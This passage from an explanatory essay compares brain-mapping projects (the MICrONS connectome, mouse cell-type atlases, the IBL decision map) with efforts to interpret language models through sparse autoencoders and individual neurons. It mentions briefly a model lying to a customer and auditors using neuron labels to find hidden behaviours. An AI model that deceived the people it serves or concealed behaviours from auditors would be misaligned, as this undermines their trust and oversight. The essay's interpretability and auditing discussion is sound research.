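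*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) found the like-to-like rule again in 706 connected pairs, using a different measure of similarity. This shows that the rule does not depend on one measure, but the pairs came from the same mouse, so it does not show that the rule holds in other animals. A better test might use V1 Deep Dive, a second dataset with activity and wiring from V1. *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* uses it alongside MICrONS.

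### How inhibitory cells choose their targets

Inhibitory cells make up little more than a tenth of cortical neurons. Some studies had found that they connect to nearly all nearby cells, while others had found some that connect selectively to particular targets. Nobody knew which pattern was more common.

Schneider-Mizell, Bodor and colleagues (2024), in *Cell-type-specific inhibitory circuitry from a connectomic census of mouse visual cortex*, examined 1,352 neurons in a column of V1 that was 100 micrometres wide and ran through all the layers. The team made more than 46,000 edits to the neurons' tracings. They found 70,884 synapses from inhibitory cells onto excitatory ones, and most inhibitory cells concentrated their synapses on a few types of excitatory cell. The final version appeared with the other main MICrONS papers in April 2025.

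This finding also needed a control for the total number of synapses on each cell type. For example, two excitatory types sit side by side in layer 2. One receives about 95 synapses per cell from the column's inhibitory cells, and the other receives 38. But the first type has 80 percent more synapses in total, so it would receive more inhibition even if inhibitory cells had no preference between the two.

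For each inhibitory cell, the team therefore made 1,000 random draws of synapses from those at the same depths and on the same parts of the target cells. They then checked whether the real cell connected to each type of target cell more or less often than the random draws did. They had sorted the inhibitory cells into 18 groups with similar targets, and 17 of these groups consistently favoured or avoided at least one type. But one group that connected mainly to layer 2 cells showed no consistent preference for them, because its axons stayed in a thin band where there was little else to connect to. An inhibitory cell can thus have a narrow set of targets because of where its axon grows, or because it forms synapses with only some of the cells it meets.

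The team also found an unexpected kind of cell. Of 29 cells in the column that mainly inhibit other inhibitory cells, 21 targeted cells that act on the outer dendrites of excitatory neurons, as earlier work had suggested. The other eight targeted cells that act on or near the cell body, such as basket cells. Together, these eight connected to 56 of the 58 cells in the column that act on or near the cell body.

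The axons in this study were also incomplete, with an estimated 50 to 75 percent of their output synapses. A more basic limit is that the microscope recorded activity only in excitatory neurons, so the result comes from the wiring alone. The Transmitter's headline, *Inhibitory cells work in concert to orchestrate neuronal activity in mouse brain*, goes too far, because cells can share targets without firing together.

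Znamenskiy, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Functional specificity of recurrent inhibition in visual cortex*, recorded one class of inhibitory cells directly and measured both their responses and their connections. These cells most strongly inhibited the neighbours that excited them strongly and responded to the same visual stimuli. The study is smaller than MICrONS and covers far fewer kinds of cell, but it shows more about what inhibition does during vision.

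### What was new, and what needed the scale

| Finding | Earlier evidence | What the finding required |
|---|---|---|
| Similar neurons connect more often within V1 | Several small studies | Activity and wiring, but not a cubic millimetre |
| The same rule holds between areas and in more layers | Little | Activity, and axons long enough to cross areas |
| Similar responses predict synapses, but matching locations do not | Mixed | A digital twin, and dense tracing to find the cells that did not connect |
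| Neurons with a shared input resemble one another more than the pair rule predicts | Hints | Many recorded partners for each neuron |
| Inhibitory cells prefer certain excitatory types | Individual examples | Wiring alone, with whole dendrites in every layer |
| Some inhibitory cells specialise in basket cells and their relatives | None that the team expected | Wiring alone, and a census of all the cells in a column |

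Gord Fishell, a Harvard neurobiologist outside the project, told The Transmitter that hints of many of the inhibitory results had "been coming in multiple ways". His description fits much of the table. MICrONS mostly turned scattered examples into general statements and showed how common each pattern is. This is useful because a handful of recorded pairs can't establish whether a preference is the rule or an exception.

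Later papers have looked for patterns among larger sets of neurons. *Specific inhibition and disinhibition in the higher-order structure of a cortical connectome* (Reimann, Egas Santander and colleagues, 2024) found that excitatory connections form large, non-random arrangements through which signals flow mainly forward. This could be a principle that small samples would miss. But *Spatial continuity of neurons explains non-random network architecture* (2026) offers a simpler explanation in its title. A branch that reaches one cell also passes close to that cell's neighbours, so some patterns could arise from the shape of neurons without any special rule.

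### Did machine learning improve?

Combining wiring with activity has not revealed new principles so far, at least in the way IARPA intended. MICrONS Explorer's *Publications from the MICrONS Datasets* lists ten main papers, and none presents a better method for the abilities IARPA named. The map has benefited from neural networks more than it has improved them.

The consortium's best answer is a parallel between brains and artificial networks. Ding and colleagues trained a network of 1,000 units to classify images, and like-to-like connections emerged without anyone designing them. Removing those connections reduced accuracy more than removing random ones of the same strength. Juan Lerma, a Spanish neuroscientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Published a detailed map of the connections between brain cells in mice* (2025), considers such shared principles fundamental for designing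 artificial networks. But the experiment also suggests that if ordinary training already produces this pattern, engineers gain little from learning that the cortex has it.

Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, tested the original idea more directly. They used data from nearly 12,000 MICrONS neurons to set up small recurrent networks, then trained them on three simple decision tasks, such as judging the main direction of noisy motion. One version that used all the biological information reached 92, 87 and 95 percent accuracy on the tasks, while several versions that lacked some of that information stayed near chance on two of them.

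Most of the gain came from starting weights based on correlations in the neurons' activity. The neurons' real positions helped somewhat, and a term derived from the wiring had the smallest and least consistent effect. The networks did about as well when the team shuffled which neuron received which starting weights, so the match between each neuron's activity and its place in the tissue, which MICrONS worked so hard to establish, made no measurable difference. The tasks are also far easier than any that companies now use machine learning for, and the baseline is weak because it stays near chance on them.

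Bae and colleagues call the dataset a first draft whose full promise will take time to realise. Clay Reid, one of the project's leaders, now hopes that other scientists will write 900 or 9,000 papers with it. This is a reasonable standard for a public resource, but it differs from the goal of revolutionising machine learning. Rafael Yuste, who promoted the BRAIN Initiative, praises the work as one of many bricks in a huge building.

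### A matched control for language models

MICrONS collected data on the structure and activity of the same network, and anyone with a language model's weights has both kinds of data too. To find a rule in the MICrONS data, Ding and colleagues also needed a specific question and a matched control.

Suppose a researcher notices that features which respond to the same texts tend to have strong links between them. Frequent activity could explain this, because a feature that is active very often will coincide with many others and may also have stronger links for reasons unrelated to meaning. The researcher should therefore compare strongly linked pairs with weakly linked pairs from the same two layers whose features are active equally often. The pairs don't need to be matched for physical closeness, because every later layer has access to the residual stream. If the strongly linked pairs no longer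 respond more alike, as happened for edge angles in the mouse, there is no rule to report. If they still do, the researcher can remove the links and compare the damage with that from removing random links of equal strength. The test is also easy to repeat on other models, whereas Ding and colleagues had one mouse.

### A principle that only a full map could give

Researchers found the like-to-like rule by tracing the axons of fewer than 0.2 percent of the neurons in the volume. They needed dense tracing around those axons to find the controls, but not a complete map. A stronger case for complete maps would be a pattern that researchers can detect in the whole map but not in random samples.

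Loops are a good candidate. Suppose a signal passes through four connections and returns to the neuron where it started. If a map includes each connection with a probability of 50 percent, it will contain the whole loop only 6 percent of the time (0.5⁴). At 75 percent, it will contain the loop 32 percent of the time. A sample of a few neurons would miss nearly all such loops, however carefully people had proofread it.

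An excess of loops would count as a principle only if it were also larger than the shapes and positions of the neurons predict, and if it appeared in a second animal. Neuroscientists can't run this test on the cortex until they have fully reconstructed many more axons. Interpretability researchers can already run a version of it by hiding 90 percent of a model's known features and checking which of their findings they could still have made.

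## Are there natural parts to list? Cell types and the features of language models

Hiding 90 percent of a model's features, or counting loops among them, is worth doing only if features are natural parts of the model. A part is natural if researchers would find it with several different methods, as anatomists with different instruments would all find the heart. A cell type or feature that appears only with one method, or only at one setting of it, may reflect the method more than the brain or the model. Cell censuses and feature dictionaries both have this problem, but census makers have had more ways to check their work.

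### How a census sorts cells

*A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues, 2023) presents the BRAIN Initiative's census of the whole mouse brain. The researchers measured gene activity in about 7 million cells from 317 mice, equal to roughly 5 percent of the number in one mouse brain, and kept the 4 million that passed quality control.

Sequencing produces a list of numbers for each cell, one per gene, showing how much the cell was using that gene. Software links cells with similar lists and looks for clusters, which are groups of cells with many links to each other and few to other cells. It then divides each cluster again in the same way. Any two clusters must differ greatly in their use of at least eight genes. For example, a gene used by 60 percent of the cells in one cluster counts toward the eight only if fewer than 18 percent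 of the cells in the other use it.

The final list has 5,322 clusters, which the team grouped into 1,201 supertypes, 338 subclasses and 34 classes. A stricter rule would have given fewer clusters and a looser one more. *Advances in the Comprehensive Tree Shrew Brain Atlas* lists another atlas of the whole mouse brain, made with different techniques, that has only 308. Neither number is wrong, because the number of cell types in a mouse depends on how finely researchers choose to divide them.

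Breaking up brain tissue damages many cells, and two cells sometimes stick together and look like one cell with a strange mixture of active genes. The early rounds of clustering produced 1,134 clusters of damaged or stuck-together cells, which were plainly not cell types. Yao and colleagues warn that some of the clusters they kept may not be true types either. Breaking up the tissue also destroys large neurons more often than small ones, so the census may lack some types from the midbrain and hindbrain.

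### Evidence from outside the gene data

Location is the best check on the clusters, because the clustering software did not use it. The team measured 500 genes in another 4.3 million cells, in intact slices of brain, and assigned each cell to the cluster it most resembled. Every subclass of neuron was confined to a particular region, whereas the cells of an arbitrary cluster should be scattered. Subclasses with similar gene activity also usually lay near each other. *Molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the whole mouse brain* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) presents a companion atlas, and data from the laboratory that made it showed the subclasses in largely the same places. The two teams shared several members and a list of types, so this agreement is better evidence for the locations than for the types.

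The finest divisions are less certain. The team held back a fifth of the cells at a time and had a classifier sort them. The classifier was right 98 percent of the time for a typical subclass and 87 percent for a typical cluster.

A cluster could also reflect a temporary state of the cell, such as its response to the time of day, so the team collected 1.1 million of its cells from mice in the dark half of their daily cycle. The activity of many clock genes differed in these cells, but the cells still clustered with the others in all but one subclass, which had only 22 cells.

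Shape and electrical behaviour are harder to check at this scale. In Patch-seq, a researcher records one neuron through a fine glass pipette, then sequences its RNA and traces its shape. *An atlas of primate insular cortex reveals a signal-processing strategy* reports gene activity for 122,663 macaque cells but Patch-seq for only 578 neurons. Existing atlases do not combine the three kinds of information, according to *A multimodal spatial atlas of transcriptomic, morphological, and electrophysiological cell type densities* (Verasztó, Roussel and colleagues, 2026), which uses Patch-seq data to connect them across the mouse brain. Even with such data, some differences are gradual and offer no obvious place for a boundary. *Patch-seq analysis reveals transcriptomic correlates of neuronal firing rate adaptation* finds that the spikes of macaque pyramidal cells, the main excitatory cells of the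 cortex, get wider from V1 to the prefrontal cortex.

Comparing species helps, because a cell type found in several is unlikely to be an accident of one dataset. Between mammals, types tend to differ in proportion, location or molecular detail, and a type rarely appears or vanishes altogether. Popular Science's *New human brain atlas is the most detailed one we’ve seen yet* reports high diversity in the human midbrain and hindbrain, which matches the mouse. *Single-cell multiomic human brain atlas reveals regulatory drivers of cortical regionality* has since examined nine regions of the cortex in six donors, measuring both gene activity and which stretches of DNA are open for use.

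This BRAIN Initiative work now aims to produce equally large atlases for humans and other primates, as well as atlases of developing brains, according to The Scientist's *A New Cell Atlas Helps Researchers Navigate the Developing Brain*. NOMIS Foundation's *Scientists complete first drafts of developing mammalian brain cell atlases* reports that researchers in one developmental study tracked more than 770,000 cells in the mouse visual cortex. Another study found that some inhibitory neurons keep developing long after birth. A list of cell types may therefore hold only for animals of a certain age.

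The census can be useful even if some of its clusters are artificial. The Scientist's *A Neural Network Maps the Mouse Brain in Unprecedented Detail* describes a network called CellTransformer that draws the borders of brain regions from data on 3.9 million mouse cells. A few doubtful clusters should have little effect on a border that depends on thousands of cells.

### Few types where the brain learns most

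Richard Masland, who studied the retina, once estimated that the cortex might contain as many as 1,000 cell types. The atlases show that the cortex does not have the most varied cells, although that seemed a reasonable expectation for the part of the brain most involved in thought. Yao and colleagues found the most clusters in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain. They found only a moderate number in the cortex and closely related structures, even though they sampled far more cells there than anywhere else.

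Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, explain this by dividing the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, and it grows by repeating the same units. The steering subsystem includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. It handles inborn drives and reflexes, and each of these needs its own circuit. Swallowing, for instance, requires dozens of muscles to contract in the right order without food entering the airway. In each subsystem, the number of types T grows with the number of neurons N roughly as

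T = c · Nᵏ

where c is a constant. The exponent k is below 1 for learning and above 1 for steering. If k were 0.2, ten times as many neurons would bring only 1.6 times as many types, while at 1.2 they would bring almost 16 times as many.

In this account, whether a patch of cortex processes faces or music depends mostly on its inputs and training, and hardly at all on its cell types. A census of cell types may therefore miss what an animal has learned. Yao and colleagues' census almost certainly does, because a typical cluster contains cells from 14 mice. If one of those mice had learned its way around a maze, the others would not share that knowledge, and it would probably be stored in synapse strengths, which the census does not measure.

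The scaling argument is still a hypothesis, since the atlases count cell types but do not measure what each region learns. Chen and Macosko also accept that steering regions change with experience. But if they are right, the case for a complete list is much stronger in some parts of the brain than in others. They think researchers will have to describe the steering circuits one by one, because these circuits may share few principles.

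Like the learning subsystem, a language model repeats a few kinds of unit an enormous number of times, so a census of those kinds would be short. A feature dictionary is meant to list the learned content that a cell census leaves out. That makes the dictionary harder to check than a cell census, because a genome builds much the same cell types in every mouse, and nothing comparable makes two models learn the same features.

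### A dictionary for overlapping concepts

Researchers began training dictionaries because of superposition. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a small network that had to represent 400 features with 30 neurons, which it could do only by overlapping the features.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to store three concepts: dogs, ships and law. The network can give each concept its own direction, 120 degrees from the others:

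- dog = (1, 0)
- ship = (−0.5, 0.87)
- law = (−0.5, −0.87)

Neither neuron stands for one concept. An SAE tries to recover the three directions from the activations x by computing

z = ReLU(W_e x + b)

x′ = W_d z + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, z holds the strength of each feature, and x′ is the SAE's reconstruction of x. The matrices W_e and W_d and the vectors b and c are numbers that training adjusts. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature and has length 1. In this notation, the loss that training minimises is

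|x − x′|² + λ|z|₁

where |z|₁ is the sum of the strengths.

Suppose the SAE has found the right directions and uses them as both the rows of W_e and the columns of W_d, with b and c at zero and λ at 0.1.

| Text about | x | W_e x | z (dog, ship, law) | x′ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 + 0.1 = 0.10 |
| The law of shipping | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0) | 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35 |

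For the text about dogs, ReLU removes the interference from the other two concepts and the reconstruction is perfect. For the text about the law of shipping, two overlapping concepts are active together and partly cancel, so the SAE recovers both at half strength. Superposition works well only for concepts that rarely occur together.

### One dog or many breeds

The loss does not specify how fine a feature should be. Suppose another layer represents poodles as (1, 0.3) and terriers as (1, −0.3), and λ is again 0.1. Several dictionaries could describe these animals:

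| Dictionary | Squared error | Sum of strengths | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" only | 0.09 | 1 | 0.190 |
| "Dog", plus an entry for each breed's difference from it | 0 | 1.3 | 0.130 |
| "Poodle" and "terrier" | 0 | 1.04 | 0.104 |

The dictionary of breeds has the lowest loss, so an SAE with a spare entry will tend to lose the general feature "dog" altogether, which is called feature splitting. The model may well use the concept "dog", but a researcher would not find it in the dictionary. In a related fault, called absorption, the general feature survives but stops responding to some of the cases it should cover, because a more specific feature responds to them instead.

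Choosing the size of a dictionary is much like choosing how many genes must separate two clusters. But the census by Yao and colleagues keeps all four levels, so a reader can move from a cluster up to its subclass. An ordinary SAE has only one level, and making it larger can remove a general feature as well as add specific ones.

Google DeepMind's team found that changing an SAE's size changes the list of features it learns. The random numbers at the start of training also affect the list. Suppose there are three dog breeds, all equally different from each other, and the SAE has only two entries for dogs. One entry has to cover two breeds, and each of the three possible pairings gives the same loss, so the random numbers determine which pairing the SAE learns. Real SAEs have the same problem. When researchers train several on the same activations from different random starts, the dictionaries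 overlap only in part.

In 2024 these doubts attracted less attention than the size of the dictionaries. Anthropic published a series of them with millions of features from its model Claude Sonnet. A comment in *i am the golden gate bridge* recommends browsing 1,000 randomly chosen features from each training run. Such a sample is a better guide to the average feature than the famous Golden Gate Bridge feature is. The reconstructions were also poorer than they looked. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a model made its predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

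### The return to neurons

Some researchers have since gone back to studying MLP neurons, which requires no second network. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether neurons are as poor a unit of analysis as their reputation suggested. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the start of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and measured how much more likely it was to continue with "have" than "has". They then kept a small set of neurons working and fixed all the others at their average activation.

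About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the preference, which is about as few as the SAE features needed. Earlier comparisons used the output of the whole MLP, where the contributions of different neurons are already mixed, and this made the necessary set about 100 times larger. Part of the case against neurons therefore came from measuring in the wrong place. However, subject-verb agreement is a simple task, and a model may need far more neurons for a complicated one.

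In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, made a much broader claim. Nick Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had helped to find some of the original evidence for superposition. The claim concerns neuron poles. In many current models, an MLP neuron computes

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where g and u are fixed vectors and SiLU is a function that stays close to zero for strongly negative inputs. The result can be positive or negative, and each sign is a pole. In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job and another 7 percent have two related ones. Only 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained.

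In 2023, by contrast, the typical neuron in Bricken and colleagues' small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable. Better tools and newer models explain some of the difference, but so does a broader idea of what counts as one job. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata watched the neuron develop and counts one job with an offshoot, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might count two unrelated jobs. Cammarata admits that the percentages depend on where you draw the line, so the 90 percent figure is best read as "most".

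Cammarata's work on InceptionV1, an older image model, is more convincing because it includes a comparison. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer made sense. After Cammarata retrained it with newer architectural improvements, at the same size and on the same data, 99 to 100 percent of them were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were all broadly readable. A single neuron responded to many kinds of car in the small versions, while separate neurons responded to particular cars in the large ones. So neurons split too, but the network's size and training determine how finely, and no researcher has to choose a dictionary size.

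Cammarata also rejects the best-known example of superposition, in which an image model seemed to represent cars using dog neurons, because nothing later in the network uses that combination. This removes an important piece of evidence, but it does not show that superposition never happens. The network that stored 400 features in 30 neurons could only have done so through superposition.

### Testing the descriptions

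*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides measurements to accompany Cammarata's essay, and Goodfire published an online atlas of neurons alongside it. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92 percent of the experts' activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. Most neurons had a single role or one role that mattered far more than the rest, although a neuron for Colorado also had a rare second role related to tornadoes.

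AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron they studied, and the team tested the descriptions in several ways. A judge model given a description could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, but this test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. When a neuron was switched off, activations simulated from its description repaired 73 percent of the damage that the team thought could be repaired. The agents also wrote new texts that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This result is the most impressive because an agent that had only memorised a neuron's usual examples would struggle to write such texts.

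*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that the sparsity figures come from one model and leave out an expert that the model uses for every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons, not 8. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how each model sorts tokens between experts. The inneratom-ai group has not yet repeated that check on Goodfire's model, and its own test of the 90 percent estimate was still to come at the end of November 2026.

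Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. It uses the Jacobian lens to turn the neuron's output into words. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It seems to have two unrelated functions when judged by its inputs, but in both cases it adds "John". Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases sampled.

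The example also shows a weakness in older catalogues. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) had described every neuron in the same model, and on automated measures its descriptions were about as good as a human expert's. Its description of this neuron does not mention John, because it covers only the texts that activate the neuron.

### From named parts to explained behaviour

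Even if every neuron had an accurate label, someone who wanted to know why a model lied to a customer would still have to work out how thousands of neurons combined to produce the lie, and larger models use more neurons per token. The labels would also leave out what attention does. Facts are an easier case, but Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Most of those neurons represented something related to the fact, so a researcher could at least interpret them individually.

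testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks whether an explanation tells a researcher more about what a model will do than simply reading the prompt would. It is easy to label a neuron that fires on Colorado in ordinary text. Safety researchers worry more about unusual situations, so the essay proposes testing descriptions on jailbreaks, nonsense, strange tokens and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, has a more basic complaint, that the field lacks a clear account of what the units of computation in a network are. If that is right, even a complete set of good labels could be for the wrong units.

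Labels can be useful before anyone answers these objections. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with the neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and the neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

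### Tests for a parts list

A good entry should reappear when researchers repeat the work. Yao and colleagues could divide their mice into two groups, cluster each group's cells separately and keep the clusters that match. SAE researchers could train ten dictionaries from different random starts and trust only the features that appear in at least eight. A language model's neurons stay the same each time researchers examine it, and anyone can count them. That gives enumerative safety the independent count it lacked, but only of neurons, and a dangerous tendency could depend on a combination of them. Descriptions of the neurons still need testing. Two agents could describe the same 100 neurons separately, and a third could try to match the descriptions without seeing the neurons' numbers.

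Evidence that wasn't used to make the list should also support it. For cell types, that evidence is location, shape and electrical behaviour. For a neuron in a language model, a researcher could write a description from the texts that activate the neuron, then check the description against what the neuron adds to the residual stream. The older description of the "John" neuron would fail this check.

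The hardest test for a cell census is to predict the effect of an intervention. Chen and Macosko cite experiments in which stimulating particular groups of cells in rodents produced thirst, itch or nausea. A census would pass if researchers could predict such an effect from a cluster's genes and location before anyone had stimulated it. Arora and colleagues did something similar in a language model. When they changed the activations of neurons that link a city to its state, the model named a different state capital.

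In a stricter version, a researcher would use only the descriptions to predict how switching off certain neurons will change a model's answers to jailbreaks and other unusual prompts. A colleague who knows the prompts but has no descriptions would predict the same changes. If the colleague's predictions were just as accurate, the descriptions would have added nothing.

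## Can a function be assigned to a place? The brain-wide map of a decision

A list of parts does not show what each part does. Neuroscientists have usually investigated this by picking a brain region they suspected of a role in some behaviour and looking for activity related to that behaviour. This can identify a relevant region, but it misses any that nobody thought to record. Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, add that researchers have sometimes silenced such a region and seen little change in what the animal did.

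The International Brain Laboratory (IBL) therefore recorded from almost the whole mouse brain while mice made one simple kind of decision.

### One task in many laboratories

The IBL began in 2017 with 21 laboratories, some experimental and some theoretical. *An International Laboratory for Systems and Computational Neuroscience* (Abbott, Angelaki and colleagues, 2017) explains that most laboratories study one or two regions at a time, with their own tasks, definitions of regions and analysis software. If two of them disagree, small differences in method may be the only reason. To avoid this problem and pool their recordings, the IBL's experimenters agreed on one task, one apparatus design and one way of processing the data.

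The plan combined elements of both strategies. Choosing a task limited what the researchers could learn, as in question-first work, but they did not choose the regions in advance. Once they had the map, individual postdocs would use it to pursue narrower hypotheses.

In the task, a mouse with its head held still faces a screen. A striped patch called a grating appears on the left or right, and the mouse has 60 seconds to move it to the centre by turning a wheel with its front paws. A correct turn earns a drop of water, and a wrong one brings a burst of noise and a short wait. The grating's contrast varies from full to zero. At zero contrast the grating is invisible, but one side is still correct.

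For the first 90 trials, the grating is equally likely to appear on either side. It then appears on one side 80 percent of the time for a block of 20 to 100 trials, after which the other side becomes more likely. Nothing signals the switch, so the mouse has to infer it from experience. The mice chose correctly on 81 percent of all trials and on 59 percent of trials with no visible grating, where they could rely only on expectation.

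### Did the laboratories get the same results?

Pooling data makes sense only if the laboratories measure the same thing, which they did for behaviour. In *Standardized and reproducible measurement of decision-making in mice*, Aguillon-Rodriguez, Angelaki and colleagues (2021) trained 140 mice in seven laboratories and found that performance was very similar across laboratories.

Neural recordings were harder to reproduce. In *Reproducibility of in vivo electrophysiological measurements in mice* (Banga, Benson and colleagues, 2025), ten laboratories aimed a Neuropixels probe at the same spot in the brain, 121 times in all. The planned track ran through a visual area, the hippocampus and the thalamus. The team called a measurement reproducible if it differed between laboratories no more than chance would explain.

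Basic measurements, including firing rates and the number of neurons per probe, mostly passed. A classifier given several of these measurements could identify the region a recording came from, but not the laboratory that made it.

Aiming was less precise, with probes entering the brain an average of 0.36 millimetres from the planned point and some missing the thalamic targets altogether. Responses to the task also varied between laboratories. In the visual area, the share of neurons that responded to the grating differed because of four mice in one laboratory. In part of the thalamus, one laboratory saw no average change in firing when the mouse began to move, while another saw a large change. Either laboratory alone could have published a confident but misleading account of that region.

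The IBL dealt with the aiming errors by imaging each brain afterwards to find where the probe had been. Banga and colleagues also published ten quality rules for recordings, and many of the sessions they discarded were obvious outliers. After all exclusions, 82 sessions remained, so few per laboratory that the tests could still have missed some modest differences.

### Slow drifts and false discoveries

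Pooling does not protect against another kind of error, nonsense correlations. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* gives an example based on the IBL's task. Suppose a probe picks up a neuron for the first 100 trials, then shifts and loses it. If those trials happened to be a left block, the neuron will seem to fire more during left blocks. In 2021 the neuroscientist Guido Meijer illustrated the problem with a satirical study in which 70 percent of mouse neurons correlated with the price of cryptocurrency.

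Standard tests can find false relationships because they treat every trial as independent evidence, although both the blocks and the recordings change slowly. In *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, Harris (2020) simulated ten neurons with random drifts and an unrelated behaviour over 200 trials. A standard test found a significant relationship in all 1,000 simulations. Cross-validation, which fits a model on some trials and tests it on others, did not prevent such errors.

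The remedy is to ask how strong the relationship would look if the blocks had come in a different order. Suppose a simplified session has four blocks of 50 trials, two left and two right, and the random order turns out to be left, left, right, right. A neuron's firing is unrelated to the blocks, but the probe is drifting away from it, so the software detects 8 spikes per trial in the first block, then 6, 4 and 2.

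| Order of blocks | Spikes per trial, left | Spikes per trial, right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **L L R R (real)** | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| L R L R | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| L R R L | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| R L L R | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| R L R L | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| R R L L | 3 | 7 | −4 |

Two of the six possible orders give a difference of at least 4 in one direction or the other, so the proper p-value is 1/3. In an ordinary test on 200 trials, the same difference could easily come out as highly significant. Six orders are too few for any result to reach significance. In the real task the blocks vary in length, so researchers can draw hundreds of alternative sequences, called pseudosessions.

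This works for the grating because the experimenters' computer decided where it appeared, but the rule behind a mouse's choices isn't known. For choice and reward, the decoding team fitted a model of each mouse's behaviour and used it to generate artificial choices, so the test is only as good as the model. For wheel speed, the team substituted movements from other sessions, including sessions with other mice. Because mice move the wheel in such similar ways, other mice's wheel speeds could also be predicted fairly well from a mouse's neurons. Without this comparison, the results would have looked better than they were.

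The error may have affected a whole line of research. In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) argue that even weak drifts can lead researchers to misidentify neurons as "action-value" neurons, which supposedly track how rewarding each available action is. A reply, *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, maintains that such neurons exist but accepts that slow fluctuations make them hard to demonstrate rigorously.

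### Four analyses of the same recordings

The finished map combines 699 probe insertions in 139 mice from 12 laboratories. It covers 279 regions, or about 94 percent of the brain's volume, according to the Simons Foundation's *How Do Our Brains Make Decisions?* (2025). The paper's headline figure of 621,733 neurons includes many signals that mix the spikes of several cells. Only 75,708 passed the tests for a well-isolated neuron, and the main analyses used 62,857 of these in 201 regions.

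Meshulam and colleagues analysed the recordings in four ways:

- **Decoding.** A simple model learns to predict, say, the side of the grating from the spikes of a region's neurons. It can detect weak signals spread over many cells, but it can't separate the grating from the choice, which usually match.
- **Single-neuron tests.** These compare a neuron's firing on trials that differ in only one respect, such as left and right gratings in the same kind of block and with the same choice. They separate the variables but miss weak signals.
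- **Population trajectories.** The team pools a region's N neurons from all mice and averages their firing over trials. If x(t) and y(t) are the lists of average rates on left and right trials, the distance between them is d(t) = |x(t) − y(t)| / √N. This shows when a region begins to distinguish the two.
- **Encoding models.** These work in reverse, predicting each neuron's firing from the events of the trial. The team removes one event and measures how much worse the prediction gets. It had no suitable null comparison for this, so it reported only the size of each effect.

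| Variable | Decoding | Single neurons | Trajectories | Encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grating, first 100 ms | Many regions, from visual cortex to hindbrain | 0.5% of neurons | 104 regions, visual areas first | Better predictions in a wide range of regions |
| Choice, last 100 ms before the wheel moves | More regions than for the grating | 4% of neurons | Many regions; largest in hindbrain and midbrain | Strong below the cortex |
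| Feedback, first 200 ms | Nearly all regions | All but a few regions | Every region | Reward had the largest effect of any event |
| Wheel speed | 163 of 201 regions | Not used | Not used | Large, especially in parts of the hindbrain |

A neuron counted as responsive to the grating if it passed two versions of the single-neuron test, with thresholds of 0.001 and 0.05. The team multiplied these to get an expected false-positive rate of 0.005 percent. This assumes that false positives on the two versions are independent, although both use the same spikes. Even if every false positive on the stricter version also passed the other, the rate would be 0.1 percent, so most of the 0.5 percent of neurons that passed both probably do respond to the grating. The result is less certain for regions that qualified because of a few neurons.

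The early response to the grating comes closest to a function that can be assigned to a place. The signal reached the visual thalamus after about 34 milliseconds, the primary visual cortex after 42 and another visual area after 78. Parts of the midbrain and hindbrain followed at 100 to 120 milliseconds. The signal was brief in the visual areas but built up gradually in the later regions, which also carried information about the choice.

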